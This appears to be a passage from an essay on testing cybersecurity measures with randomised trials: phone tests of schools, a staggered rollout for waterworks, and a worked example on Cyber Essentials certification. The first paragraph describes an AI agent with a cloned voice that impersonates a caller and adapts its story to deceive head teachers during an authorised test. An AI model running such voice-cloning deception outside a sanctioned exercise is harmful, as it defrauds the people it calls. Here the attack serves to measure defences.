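Six months later, testers ring every school. Heads have agreed to take part but don't know the date. Half of the calls follow a fixed script. In the other half, an AI agent with a cloned voice is given the school's name and recent news, and can change its story when a head resists, perhaps by insisting that the published number is out of order. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the benefit remains when the attacker adapts. The ministry also sends some genuine test messages, because otherwise a school that ignores every order would get a perfect score. The tester ends each call before anyone sends a child home. The researchers publish their plan before the first call,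 and they publish the results whatever they are.

A government can often test a measure by randomising the order in which sites receive it, even if it can't withhold the whole programme from half the country. If it plans to isolate the controllers of 40 waterworks over four years, it could draw lots for the order and have testers attack both the finished sites and replicas of those still waiting.

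Offering certification at random would also settle much of the argument about Cyber Essentials. Suppose the government offers free certification to 7,000 firms chosen at random from 14,000, and 40% accept. Careful firms would be about equally common in both groups, so their lower risk would not make certification look more effective than it is. If 4% of firms with the offer make an insurance claim, against 5% of those without it, the offer cut the share of firms claiming by one percentage point. If no other firms were certified and the offer helped only those that accepted it, certification cut the share among those firms by 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 points.
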